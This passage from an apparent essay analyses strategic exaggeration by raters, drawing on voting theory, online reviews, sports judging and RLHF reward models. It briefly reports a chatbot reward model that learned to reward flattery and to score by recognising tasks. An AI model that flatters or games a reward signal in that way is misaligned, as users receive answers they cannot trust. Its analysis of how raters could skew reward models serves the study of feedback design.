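The reports no longer show how much the raters disagree, though a developer who needs only the mean might not mind. If the five raters had thought the answer deserved 4.5, 4.8, 5, 5.2 and 5.5, they would also have reported 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. A panel in close agreement would therefore produce the same reports as a deeply divided one, and the spread of ratings wouldn't help anyone find contentious prompts or decide which answers need a second look.

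The mean holds up in these examples because exaggerations in opposite directions roughly cancel, but they don't always. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, show that in a large group whose honest mean is 5, the equilibrium mean can lie anywhere between about 2.9 and 7.1. They describe this shift of 2.1 points as the largest possible, but a lopsided group can produce a slightly larger one. Suppose half the raters think an answer deserves 0 and the other half think it deserves just over 5. The honest mean is about 2.5, but in equilibrium the second half all report 10, so the mean rises to 5.

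Honest raters lose influence when only some people exaggerate. If five raters think an answer deserves a 7 and five think it deserves a 3, the honest mean is 5. If the second group reports 0 while the first stays honest, the mean drops to 3.5, close to the 3 that the second group wanted. This gives even scrupulous raters a reason to exaggerate, if only to cancel out the people who already do.

Renault and Trannoy show that, with equally weighted voters, averaging is the only rule that meets two conditions. If everyone has the same ideal, the rule must choose it. And if one person's ideal rises by some amount while another's falls by the same amount, the result must stay the same. The second condition makes the size of a disagreement count, which a developer who collects cardinal feedback presumably wants, but it also means that overstating a disagreement changes the result.

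In experiments, people exaggerate less than the theory predicts. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, tested models that made conflicting predictions about the size of the bias, and their participants' results fell between the honest and the strategic outcome. Louis and colleagues got results much closer to the equilibrium in their experiment, and Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, found equilibrium behaviour where the best strategy was easy to spot.

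### Choosing among several answers

So far, each rater has wanted one answer to receive a particular score. In training, though, an answer's score matters mainly relative to other answers' scores, because the language model learns to favour higher-scoring answers. The closest parallel in voting theory is score voting, in which each voter scores every candidate on a fixed scale and the candidate with the highest total wins.

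Suppose a rater values answer A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0. Giving A a 10 and C a 0 is both honest and effective. B is harder to score because its best score depends on which answers are close to winning. The table shows two possible sets of totals from the other raters, and which answer wins after this rater adds their scores.

| Other raters' totals | Honest: 10, 6, 0 | B lowered: 10, 0, 0 | B raised: 10, 10, 0 |
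|---|---|---|---|
| A 500, B 505, C 450 | B wins | A wins | B wins |
| A 450, B 500, C 507 | C wins | C wins | B wins |

In the first row, the race is between A and B, and the rater's favourite, A, loses because the rater gave B six points. In the second, A has no chance, and six points are too few for B to beat C. Instead of scoring B honestly, the rater would have got a better result by giving B the lowest score in the first row and the highest in the second.

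A rater who doesn't know the totals has to weigh the two possibilities. In a large group, any single point is about as likely as any other to change the winner, so the expected benefit of each point for B is proportional to

6 × (chance of a close race between B and C) − 4 × (chance of a close race between A and B)

The 6 is what the rater gains if B beats C, and the 4 is what they lose if B beats A. If a close race between B and C is as likely as one between A and B, the result is positive. Each point is worth the same, so B should get all 10. If a close race between A and B is twice as likely as one between B and C, the result is negative and B should get 0. A score of 6 is as good as any other only if the race between A and B is exactly one and a half times as likely, because every score from 0 to 10 is then equally good.

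If all voters reason this way, they use only the two ends of the scale, and score voting becomes approval voting, in which each voter either approves or doesn't approve each candidate. With three answers, exaggeration erases some distinctions but doesn't reverse any. This rater might give B the same score as A or C, but has no reason to score C above B or B above A.

### Why a finer scale doesn't help

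Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, prove that giving a rating scale more points makes no difference to who can win in large electorates of strategic voters. Their theorem covers any rule that adds up points, and it depends on what they call extremal ballots. A ballot is one voter's full list of scores. It is extremal if it doesn't give every candidate the same score and isn't a weighted average of other permitted ballots.

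The honest ballot of 10, 6, 0 isn't extremal, because it is 60% of the way from 10, 0, 0 to 10, 10, 0. With three candidates and whole-number scores from 0 to 10, only six of the 1,331 possible ballots are extremal. These six use only 0s and 10s, with at least one of each.

The theorem implies that two rules are strategically equivalent if they have the same extremal ballots after rescaling. Every equilibrium under one rule then has a counterpart under the other, with the same likely winners and the same expectations about which candidates might tie. A 5-point scale, a 100-point scale and a thumbs up or down all have the same extremal ballots after rescaling, so they are all strategically equivalent to approval voting.

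The proof uses the fact that each additional point for a given option has the same expected value. The expected benefit of voting 10, 6, 0 is therefore 60% of the benefit of 10, 10, 0 plus 40% of the benefit of 10, 0, 0. A weighted average can't be larger than both of the numbers that go into it, so at least one of the extreme ballots is at least as good as the honest one. If a group of voters casts 10, 6, 0 in equilibrium, both extremes must be equally good for them. Sixty percent of the group could switch to 10, 10, 0 and forty percent to 10, 0, 0, and the expected totals would stay the same.

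Kagrecha and colleagues found that a finer scale can be worth having when raters are honest. A developer who adds points to a rating scale therefore relies on most raters to answer honestly.

### Small panels and pooled data

The theorem fails in small electorates, where a single ballot can change the totals so much that each additional point no longer has the same effect. Suppose only two other people rate the answers, and their combined scores for A, B and C are equally likely to be (8, 9, 3) or (2, 9, 14). Our rater, who values the answers at 10, 6 and 0, again gives A a 10 and C a 0.

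| Score for B | Winner if totals are 8, 9, 3 | Winner if totals are 2, 9, 14 | Rater's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | C | 5 |
| 6 | A | B | 8 |
| 10 | B | B | 6 |

An honest 6 is now better than either extreme because it is high enough for B to beat C and low enough for A to beat B. Núñez and Laslier construct a full equilibrium with this property, in which seven voters score three candidates from 0 to 2. Two of the voters do strictly best by giving their second choice a 1, because they can't predict how many points another voter will give their favourite. Even so, adding more grades in small elections has little effect on which candidates can win, according to a related paper, *Overstating*.

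A reward model has features of both cases. Very few people judge each prompt, and in the basic version of RLHF that Conitzer and colleagues describe, only one person does. If that person's rating alone set the reward, n in the best-report formula would be 1 and their best report would be their honest view.

But a reward model learns from all the prompts together. Suppose a thousand raters each score one refusal, each on a different prompt, and the reward model can learn only one score for all refusals. Under squared error, that score will be the mean of the thousand ratings. Each rater can move it by at most a hundredth of a point, so nearly everyone who disagrees with it does best by reporting 0 or 10. A real reward model can score sensible and silly refusals differently, so the effective number of raters is smaller and depends on how much rating one answer changes the scores of others.

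Training differs from an election in another way, since the language model doesn't have to settle on a single winner. With the standard penalty for moving away from its starting point, the best it can do is give each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(reward/τ)

where a larger τ means a stronger penalty. If one rater's report raises the reward for B by a small amount δ, that rater's average utility from the model's answers changes by approximately

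(δ/τ) × (probability of B) × (utility of B − average utility of the model's answers)

The sign depends only on the last bracket, so a strategic rater should give the top mark to anything better than the model's average output and the lowest mark to anything worse. Suppose an early version of the model produces A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%. The average utility for our rater is 3.8, so they should give B a 10. If a later version produces A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%, the average is 8.5 and they should give B a 0. The rating drops from 10 to 0 even though the rater's opinion of B hasn't changed.

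When many raters contribute to the same pattern of behaviour, their incentives probably resemble those of voters in a large electorate. This is an inference from the mathematics, since these voting papers don't study reward models. Each rater also has very little at stake, so even a slight preference for honesty could outweigh the benefit of exaggerating. An organised group that controls a sizeable share of the ratings has more to gain. Its members may do better with carefully chosen middle scores than extreme ones if their combined extreme scores would push the reward past their target.

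### How much intensity survives

*The "Nursery Effect"*, an essay that defends score voting, argues that strategic voters tend to save extreme scores for the candidates who might win. Exaggerating about a candidate with no chance gains practically nothing, so a voter can give that candidate an honest 23 out of 99. Under approval voting, the same voter would have to choose between 0 and 99.

In RLHF, the equivalent of a hopeless candidate is an answer that the model almost never writes. The formula above includes the probability of B, so if the utility gap is the same, exaggerating about an answer with a 1% chance of appearing has a thirtieth of the effect of exaggerating about one with a 30% chance. But raters usually judge answers sampled from the model itself, so they would rarely see the answers they are most likely to rate honestly.

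In *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, Lehtinen (2008) offers another defence of strategic voting, arguing that vote totals can reflect the strength of voters' preferences even when every ballot is extreme. The more a voter likes their second choice, the more likely they are to approve it, because they have more to gain if it beats the worst candidate and less to lose if it beats their favourite.

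Suppose a large group of raters all value A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0, but disagree about which race is likely to be close. A rater gives B a 10 if they think a close race involving B has less than a 60% chance of being against A, and a 0 otherwise. If these beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, 60% of raters give B a 10 and 40% give it a 0. The mean is 6, the same as if everyone had rated honestly. If they had valued B at 2, the mean would have been 2. But if everyone believes that a close race involving B is equally likely to be against A or C, they all give B a 10, and the mean is 10 whether they value B at 6 or 9.

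Lehtinen tested the argument by simulating elections with 2,001 voters and three candidates. The voters had imperfect information about the candidates' chances, like that from opinion polls, and voted to maximise their expected utility. In some simulations, one candidate was a strong second choice and another a weak one. In one such setting, about 87% of the voters whose second choice was the strong one also approved that candidate, compared with about 12% for the weak one. The candidate with the highest total utility usually won, whether voters were strategic or sincere.

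The mechanism worked less well when voters were overconfident about the candidates' chances, because they often thought their second vote couldn't matter and approved only their favourite. With 21 voters instead of 2,001, the best candidate won less often, because individual quirks in taste and belief didn't average out. These results suggest that exaggerated ratings could still be useful in bulk for AI training, provided that many raters judge similar answers and have different expectations about the model. A single rating of 0 or 10 would still be weak evidence of how strongly that rater felt.

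### Stretching scores to the full scale

A developer might try to remove the advantage of extreme scores by stretching every rater's scores to fill the whole scale. Each rater's lowest score becomes 0, their highest becomes 10, and the rest move in proportion. A cautious rater who gives three answers 4, 5 and 6 would then count as having given them 0, 5 and 10, and would have as much influence as someone who used the whole scale.

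Stretching each rater's scores to fill the scale corrects for differences in how people use it, but doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. The rater who values the answers at 10, 6 and 0 already uses both ends, so stretching doesn't change their scores. They can still gain by moving B from 6 to 0 or 10. Dhillon and Mertens made the same observation in 1999 about a voting rule that adds up scores rescaled in this way. They wrote that voters, except perhaps in very small groups, would see that giving every option either the minimum or the maximum score has the greatest effect, so the rule seems to amount to approval voting.

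Dividing each rater's scores by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum suggest for prices, doesn't solve the problem either. With honest scores of 10, 6 and 0, the standard deviation is 4.1, and the adjusted gap between A and B is 0.97. If the rater lowers B to 0, the standard deviation rises to 4.7, but the adjusted gap more than doubles, to 2.12. Raising B to 10 instead widens the adjusted gap between B and C from 1.46 to 2.12.

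Stretching can also exaggerate the differences in honest ratings. Suppose a rater gives three good answers 7, 7 and 8 because they see almost no difference between them. After the developer stretches the scores, they become 0, 0 and 10, the same as those of a rater who thinks two of the answers are dangerous and the third is excellent.

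## What J-shaped online reviews show, and what they do not

Online reviews are the largest collection of voluntary ratings, and they cluster at the ends of the scale, as the theory of strategic rating predicts. A typical product on Amazon has many five-star ratings, a smaller group of one-star ratings and few in between, so a bar chart of the scores looks a little like the letter J. Most of the evidence suggests that this shape comes from self-selection, in which people with moderate opinions seldom leave a review, though exaggeration could also produce it.

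### Who buys and who reviews

Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2006), in *Can Online Word-of-Mouth Communication Reveal True Product Quality?*, compared Amazon ratings with ratings from an experiment. In the 2005 Amazon data, 78% of ratings for books, 73% for DVDs and 72% for videos were four or five stars. Products with more than 2,000 reviews also had J-shaped ratings, so small samples don't explain the pattern. In the experiment, every participant rated the same music CD, whose Amazon ratings also formed a J. The participants' ratings had a single peak. Only 3% gave it five stars and 7% gave it one, and the average was significantly lower than on Amazon.

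The researchers infer two kinds of self-selection. People mostly buy things they expect to like, which raises the scores. Buyers who love or hate a product are also more likely to review it, to "brag or moan", than those who find it average. The experiment removed both effects at once, so it can't show how much each contributed, and it covered only one CD.

Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) collected over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. They measured polarity, the share of ratings at the extremes, meaning one or five stars on a five-point scale. Evenly spread ratings would have a polarity of 40%, so they called a platform polar if it exceeded that. More than two-thirds of the platforms were polar, but RateBeer, MovieLens and Netflix averaged below 30%.

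The number of reviews per reviewer explained 39% of the variation in polarity between platforms. Someone who reviews nearly everything they try can't be picking out only the best and worst. Platforms differ in many other ways, so Schoenmueller and colleagues also compared people who had reviewed the same restaurants on Yelp. Infrequent reviewers gave one or five stars 57% of the time, while frequent reviewers did so 36% of the time.

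An experiment with about 300 students addressed the possibility that frequent reviewers have milder opinions. The researchers asked some students to review the last restaurant they had visited or the last book they had read, and others to review one they had already reviewed or would be most likely to review. Ratings of the assigned items peaked at four stars, while ratings of the chosen items were polar. The students took part for course credit and had no reason to care about anyone's average score, so choosing what to review was enough to produce polar ratings.

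### A J from honest ratings

Suppose 1,000 people buy a product, and their honest ratings have a single peak at four stars. Those with extreme opinions are more likely to post a review, but everyone who posts gives their honest rating.

| Stars | Buyers with this opinion | Share who post | Ratings posted | Share of posted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20% | 10 | 13% |
| 2 | 100 | 4% | 4 | 5% |
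| 3 | 250 | 2% | 5 | 7% |
| 4 | 400 | 4% | 16 | 21% |
| 5 | 200 | 20% | 40 | 53% |

The posted ratings form a J, although buyers at the two ends are equally likely to post. One- and five-star opinions make up 25% of the buyers but 67% of the ratings, and the mean rises from 3.6 to 4.0. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, gives the general formula:

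share of posted ratings = share of customers × (their chance of posting / average chance of posting)

In this example, the average customer has a 7.5% chance of posting a rating. Five-star buyers are 20% of customers and have a 20% chance of posting, so they leave 20% × (20 / 7.5), or 53%, of the ratings.

Exaggeration could produce the same percentages. If all 1,000 buyers posted and 600 of them moved their score one star away from the middle, some of the threes would become twos or fours, some of the twos would become ones, and most of the fours would become fives. Only the number of ratings would differ, 1,000 instead of 75. To tell the two explanations apart, a developer would need to know how many buyers stayed silent or what the people who posted really thought.

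### When the same person rates twice

A more direct test compares two ratings of the same thing by the same person. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues made this comparison in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012), with users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. Users could rate any song they heard, and their ratings influenced what their personal station played. The researchers also asked users to rate ten songs picked at random from a list of 1,000.

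According to *Dynamic Matrix Factorization with Priors on Unknown Values* (2015), low scores dominated the ratings of random songs, while the voluntary ratings were spread almost evenly across the scale. But Marlin and colleagues found that the scores agreed well in the roughly 1,700 cases where a user had rated the same song both ways. The difference between the two sets therefore came mainly from which songs people rated, rather than from people scoring the same song differently. In users' own accounts, 94% said they very often rated songs they loved and 78% said the same of songs they hated, but only 37% said so of songs they felt neutral about.

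The random ratings also show that honest opinions don't always cluster in the middle of the scale. Most people dislike most songs they wouldn't have chosen, so a large number of low scores can be accurate.

LaunchCast users were mainly adjusting their own stations, so they had no crowd average to try to change. Hotel guests who post public ratings do have one, and Karaman could compare their public ratings with private ones. A large hotel group asked guests to rate their stay from 1 to 10 in a private survey and also let them post a rating from 1 to 5 on its website. The data covered nearly 390,000 completed surveys.

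Guests with strong opinions were much more likely to post a review than those with moderate opinions. Karaman's model implies that, without an invitation, about 1.5% of guests who had privately given a rating of 1 posted a review, compared with 0.2% of those who had given a 7 and 0.6% of those who had given a 10.

The website displayed the hotel's average rating beside the button for writing a review. A guest who wanted to move that average had a reason to post a score further from it than their honest view. But guests whose private rating was below the average were more likely to raise it in public, and those above the average were more likely to lower it. For a typical hotel, Karaman estimates that the variance of these guests' ratings fell from 0.90 in private to 0.77 in public, whereas exaggeration would have increased it.

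Some of this movement may be inconsistency, since a guest who privately gave a 10 can only score lower if their public score differs. The private survey is also an imperfect record of what guests thought, because only about 2% of those invited responded and an angry guest might exaggerate to the hotel's management too. Even so, strategic exaggeration should have been easiest to see in these data, and the scores became less extreme. The data describe ordinary customers with little to gain, though, not sellers who post fake reviews.

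### What happens when platforms ask

If the J shape arises because people with moderate opinions rarely post reviews, asking more people for reviews should flatten it. The hotel group invited a random quarter of the guests who finished its survey to post a public review. In Karaman's model, the invitation raised the posting rate from 0.2% to 37% among guests who had given a 7, and from 1.5% to 59% among those who had given a 1. The proportional increase was largest among moderate guests.

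Karaman compared reviewers' private ratings with those of all surveyed guests, using a score that is 0 when the two distributions match. The score was 0.078 for guests who posted without an invitation and 0.016 for those who posted after receiving one. But invitations barely changed the average public rating. At a typical hotel, the mean private rating of all guests was 4.41 out of 5, while the estimated public mean was 4.49 without invitations and 4.51 with them. Very satisfied guests were the largest group and were still more likely than most to post, so both sets of reviews overstated satisfaction by about the same amount.

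Moderate customers may stay silent because they don't care enough to post, or because they forget. Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019), in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, show that forgetting alone could produce the pattern. In their model, a customer posts on any given day with probability r and, if they don't post, drops out for good with probability φ. The chance that they ever post is

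r / (1 − (1 − r)(1 − φ))

Suppose every customer who still remembers their experience has a 2% chance of posting about it each day. If customers with extreme experiences have a 5% chance of forgetting each day, 29% of them will eventually post. If customers with moderate experiences have a 30% chance of forgetting each day, only 6% of them will.

To test this, Brandes and colleagues varied when a European travel site emailed customers a reminder to review their hotel. Comparing customers the same number of days after their trip, they found 10% fewer extreme reviews among those who had already received the email. This fits the forgetting model, because under their assumptions a reminder would have increased the share of extreme reviews if moderate customers had merely been less keen to post. But paying people can also make reviews less extreme, as it did in an Airbnb experiment they cite,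 which added a $25 coupon to the reminder.

Other studies compare prompted and unprompted reviews. *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (Askalidis and Malthouse, 2016) examined 238,809 reviews from four online retailers. Unprompted reviews had a J-shaped distribution and averaged 3.88 stars, while reviews prompted by email averaged 4.3. The retailers didn't assign customers to the two groups at random, and nearly all of the prompted reviewers were verified buyers, while few of the others were. The timing of a request can also change who answers. *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews* (Bayerl et al., 2025) found that requests sent at weekends bring in more negative reviews.

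A prompt can also introduce a selection effect. In October 2019 the games store Steam began asking players whether they would recommend a game they had recently played. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Ask More, Hear Less*, studied 21.6 million reviews of 315 games and inferred that the first prompt appeared after three hours of play. Once Steam had introduced the prompt, players wrote 4.25 times as many reviews just after three hours of play as just before. About 96% of the additional reviews were positive, compared with 86% of those written just before three hours. Players who dislike a game have often stopped playing by then, so the prompt probably misses many of them.

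The prompt also made the score less responsive to change. Chen and colleagues tracked monthly changes in opinion using reviews from the first two hours of play, which come before any prompt. Before Steam introduced the prompt, a 10-point fall in those reviews went with a fall of about 7 points in reviews written after three to four hours. Afterwards, it went with a fall of about 2 points. This was partly because a score close to 100% has little room to move, and partly because the additional reviewers reacted less to changes. The larger number of reviews roughly made up for this loss of information. But a fall of a few points meant more than it had before, so anyone using the old thresholds to spot problems would miss many of them.

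### Thumbs up and thumbs down

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot also collect voluntary ratings. Two options can't produce a J-shaped distribution, but selective clicking still distorts the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down.

Suppose users have 1,000 conversations with a chatbot and leave 20 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click, 40% of conversations were satisfactory. But if 2.5% of satisfied users click and 15% of dissatisfied users do, the same 50 clicks come from 800 satisfactory conversations and 200 unsatisfactory ones. No one can tell from the clicks alone whether 40% or 80% of the conversations were satisfactory.

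*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system where feedback clicks suggested 34% satisfaction, but a corrected estimate was 83%. If selective clicking accounts for the whole difference, dissatisfied users were between nine and ten times as likely to click as satisfied users. The 83% is an estimate, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

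Morandi and Viswanathan also simulated selective clicking on a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored the answers. The raw share of thumbs up was 25 to 43 percentage points away from the true figure. Their correction groups conversations by topic and weights each topic by how often it occurs. With only weak assumptions about who clicks, it was still off by 22 to 33 points. The error fell to between 4 and 13 points when they supplied rough information about how often thumbs up arrive and how heavily thumbs down outweigh them. They suggest that operators can get this information from their own feedback. But the counts in the 1,000-conversation example fit two very different click rates, so an operator would probably also need outside evidence, such as a survey of randomly chosen users.

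For a reward model, it also matters which answers attract clicks. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, describes several problems with a model trained to predict thumbs up. These problems can arise even when every click is sincere. Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and clicked on the final answer, so the model favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, which taught the model to reward flattery. Because the ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down varied by task, the model could score well by recognising the task instead of judging the answer. The developers decided against training directly on these scores and used them only as an additional signal when ranking candidate answers.

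Developers can keep cases where users gave no feedback in the data, but they still have to interpret them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a team trained a reward model on whether users gave an answer a "Love" reaction, counting every answer without one as a 0. A 0 could mean the user hated the answer, thought it was fine, or never noticed the button. The team combined this model with one for safety and one for helpfulness, which it trained on comparisons by expert annotators.

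Assigned annotation largely avoids the problem because annotators have to judge every answer in a batch, including the dull ones. Schoenmueller and colleagues found that assigned ratings can be much more informative than voluntary ones, even when the raters aren't typical customers. They asked 146 online workers to rate popular songs from a fixed list, skipping any they didn't know. The workers' average ratings explained 17% of the variation in the songs' sales ranks on Amazon, while Amazon's own average ratings explained less than 1%. The comparison covered only 39 songs, so these figures are imprecise.

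Some selection remains in assigned work. The people who take annotation jobs may differ from the chatbot's users, and the developer still chooses which prompts they see. If annotators can skip tasks, the moderate or difficult cases may again go unrated.

### Would voluntary comparisons be any better?

Some chatbots occasionally show a user two answers and ask which is better. The user can't exaggerate how much they prefer one, because the system records only their choice. But they can ignore the question, and people who care more are probably more likely to answer.

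In the earlier example, 20 users find answer A extremely useful and 80 slightly prefer B. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, B wins 80% of the comparisons. If only half of A's supporters and 5% of B's vote, A gets ten votes and B gets four, so A wins 71%. The reward gap estimated by the Bradley-Terry model would change from 1.4 in favour of B to 0.9 in favour of A, even though every vote was honest.

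In this example, silence improves the result, since A has the higher average utility. Voluntary voting restores some information about intensity to ordinal feedback, because people with strong preferences are more likely to vote. But the chance of responding also depends on free time, habit and irritation, and the reward model can't separate these from the value of an answer. Voluntary voting also lets strategic raters exaggerate. They can't make one vote stronger, but they can answer every request on a subject they care about while others ignore most of them.

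Users may skip a pair because the answers look alike. If those who skip would have split the same way as those who vote, the win rate stays accurate and only becomes less precise. It becomes biased when those who skip favour one answer more than the voters do. Even when skipping doesn't bias the win rate, it leaves the reward model with many clear contrasts and few close calls to train on.

A developer can measure how many users stayed silent by recording every pair that users saw, including those they ignored. These records don't show which answers the silent users would have chosen. To find that out, the developer could pay a random sample of users to judge every pair they see.

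## Do raters exaggerate? Evidence from elections, judging panels and marketplaces

Exaggeration is hard to detect in voluntary reviews, because the same distribution of scores can result from some people not leaving reviews or from reviewers overstating their views. Better evidence comes from settings where the same people score every candidate or performance and researchers know which result those raters might want. Raters in these settings sometimes overstate their views, but usually by far less than the scale allows.

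### Voters with a grading scale

During the French presidential elections of 2012 and 2017, researchers invited people who had just voted to vote again under experimental rules. These included score voting (which the researchers call evaluative voting). Under score voting, a strategic voter should use only the lowest and highest grades.

Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020) report the 2017 results in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*. In the Normandy town of Hérouville-Saint-Clair, they randomly assigned 350 voters to a scale from 0 to 3 and 311 to a scale from 0 to 5.

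| | 0–3 scale | 0–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots with only the lowest and highest grades | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| Same, counting only the five major candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Ballots that used the full range of the scale | 83.5% | 65.0% |

The second row is the fairer test of strategic voting, because a voter loses nothing by grading a hopeless candidate honestly. Even in that row, fewer than one in five ballots fit the theory, and some of those voters may have sincerely loved or hated each of the five candidates.

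The third row shows that many voters gave up influence. Nearly everyone gave somebody a 0, but about a third of voters using the 0–5 scale gave nobody a 5. A voter who grades from 0 to 3 on that scale adds three points to the gap between their best and worst candidates, when they could have added five. Baujard and colleagues see this as a drawback of longer scales, because candid voters have less influence than strategic ones.

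How often participants gave extreme grades also depended on the candidate. Participants also filled in an approval ballot. Among those who didn't approve of Marine Le Pen, only 7% gave her a middle grade on either scale. Among those who didn't approve of Emmanuel Macron, 40% gave him a middle grade on the shorter scale and 45% on the longer one. Both were serious contenders, so a purely strategic voter who opposed them would have given both a 0. The difference therefore seems to reflect honest dislike of Le Pen.

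However, these votes didn't count, so the experiment shows how people with strong opinions use a grading scale when they can't affect the result. The researchers expect more strategic voting in a binding election, where parties and the press would explain how to use the scale. Participation was also voluntary, and a little over half of the voters at these polling stations took part.

The labels on a scale can also change the result. The scales −1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 2 give a strategic voter the same choices, since each has three evenly spaced grades. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) compares the two using the 2012 experiment, which tried them in different towns. The researchers weighted the ballots to match the national vote and added 1 to every grade on the first scale so that the two were comparable. With the −1, 0, 1 scale, the average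 grade was 0.82 instead of 0.56, and Le Pen came eighth of ten candidates instead of fifth.

Part of that difference came from unmarked candidates, who received a 0, the middle grade on one scale and the lowest on the other. The 2017 experiment removed this problem by counting blanks as the lowest grade on both scales, and it assigned the scales at random within the same polling stations in Strasbourg. Little-known candidates still gained from the scale with a negative grade. François Asselineau's average rose from 0.20 to 0.36, while Le Pen's hardly changed. Voters seemed more reluctant to give an unfamiliar candidate the lowest grade when it was −1 than when it was 0.

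Voters judging real politicians use different scales in different ways, and a laboratory comparison suggests that this comes from what the numbers mean to people. In *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting*, participants whose preferences came from cash payments used the scales in similar ways.

### Judges with a favourite

Sports panels come closer to a test of deliberate exaggeration. Every judge has to score every performance, so self-selection can't explain the scores, and a judge's nationality suggests whom they might want to win. Researchers can compare a judge's score for a compatriot with the other judges' scores for the same performance.

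In *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) studied freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks in a long channel of snow and judges score each run from 0 to 100. Until 2018, the result was the mean of five judges' scores. From the 2018/19 season, the sport used six judges, occasionally seven, and a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. The table shows how many more points judges gave skiers from their own country than the other judges gave those skiers, after adjusting for how strict each judge was in general.

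| Runs | Plain mean | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Men's finals | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Men's qualifying | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Women's finals | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Women's qualifying | 0.39 | −0.02 |

The bonus under the plain mean was small but systematic. Judges' scores for the same run typically had a standard deviation of a little over 2 points, and an extra 0.37 points from one of the five judges raises the result by less than a tenth of a point. But the compatriot judge gave the highest score on the panel about 28% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

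Trimming limits how far a biased judge can move the result. Suppose five judges give a run 85, 86, 87, 88 and 89, and a sixth thinks it deserves 87. If the sixth judge reports that score, the plain mean and the trimmed mean are both 87. Reporting 99 instead raises the plain mean to 89 but the trimmed mean only to 87.5, the same trimmed mean as reporting 89. The results sheets also mark the discarded scores, so a judge who exaggerates risks looking biased for no extra gain.

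The bonus fell by about two-thirds after the rule changed, which fits this reasoning, but the evidence is weaker than the size of that fall suggests. Across all runs, the estimated change is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.57 points to a rise of 0.09. The fall was clearest in the men's finals and almost absent in the women's. Krumer and colleagues calculate that adding a sixth judge could explain at most a 20% fall. But the sport also introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between judges soon after it began trimming, and the study does not compare these contests with similar ones that kept the old rule.

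Laboratory experiments, where researchers can set the participants' goals, show a similar pattern. Puppe and Rollmann saw more honest reports under a median rule than under a mean rule, although their results for the median were mixed. Louis and colleagues found that people misreported under every rule tested, but stayed closer to their real views when the rule discarded more of the extreme reports.

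Figure skating shows that a robust rule isn't enough if judges cooperate. Before the reforms that followed the 2002 Olympics, judges gave marks from 0 to 6 for technical merit and artistic impression. A skater's placing depended on the median of the judges' rankings, so one judge's extreme marks could have little effect. Yet Zitzewitz (2012) estimates the bias towards compatriots at 0.45 standard deviations of the judges' scores for a performance, compared with about 0.16 in freeski under the plain mean (*Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*).

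Skaters with a compatriot on the panel also got higher marks from the other judges than they got at other events. Zitzewitz interprets this as a sign of vote trading, in which judges support each other's skaters. A median protects against a minority of judges, but five out of nine can decide the placing. At the 2002 Olympics, five judges allegedly agreed in advance to put a Russian pair first.

The International Skating Union responded by concealing which judge gave which mark. The total advantage of having a compatriot on the panel then rose by about 20%, though the increase could be due to chance. The union later replaced the median ranking with a trimmed mean and a more detailed scoring system, and the advantage rose slightly again. Too much changed at once to isolate the effect of the aggregation rule. The union restored the judges' names in 2016, but BuzzFeed News found that judges still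 scored skaters from their own country an average of 3.4 points higher than the rest of the panel did, across more than 1,600 performances up to December 2017.

Judges' favouritism toward compatriots varies with their career incentives, which suggests that some of it is insincere, though judges may also prefer the style they grew up with. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) reports that the international ski jumping federation picked its least biased judges for the Olympics, and that judges showed less favouritism at minor events, apparently to protect their chances of selection. In skating, national federations chose the judges and tended to pick the most biased ones, and judges were more biased at minor events than at major ones.

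Ski jumping judges also seemed to correct for one another. When one judge gave a compatriot a bonus, the other four marked the jumper down very slightly, which cancelled it out. But this correction may not be dependable. *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, by Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, also found a compatriot bonus in data from 2010 to 2017, but no sign that the other judges offset it.

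### Rivals who review each other

Competitors who rate one another may want to lower every score they give, unlike a judge who inflates the score of one favourite. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing tested this in *Peer review and competition in the Art Exhibition Game* (2016). Participants made pictures on a computer, submitted them to exhibitions and scored one another's work. Pictures with high enough average scores went on display and earned money. In the competitive version, the exhibitors shared a fixed reward, so keeping a rival's picture out could increase a reviewer's own payment.

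Competition led to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. The researchers checked the quality of the pictures by collecting more than 23,000 ratings from online workers with no stake in the game. Reviewers rejected more pictures in the competitive version, but the accepted ones were no better on average, because reviewers also rejected more good work.

This is stronger evidence of strategic rating than a compatriot bonus, because the researchers changed the incentive and had independent ratings for comparison. Ordinary AI annotators don't compete with the answers they score, so the nearest equivalent in AI would be a company rating its competitors' chatbots, or a model judging a contest it has entered.

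### Kind clients and paid-for stars

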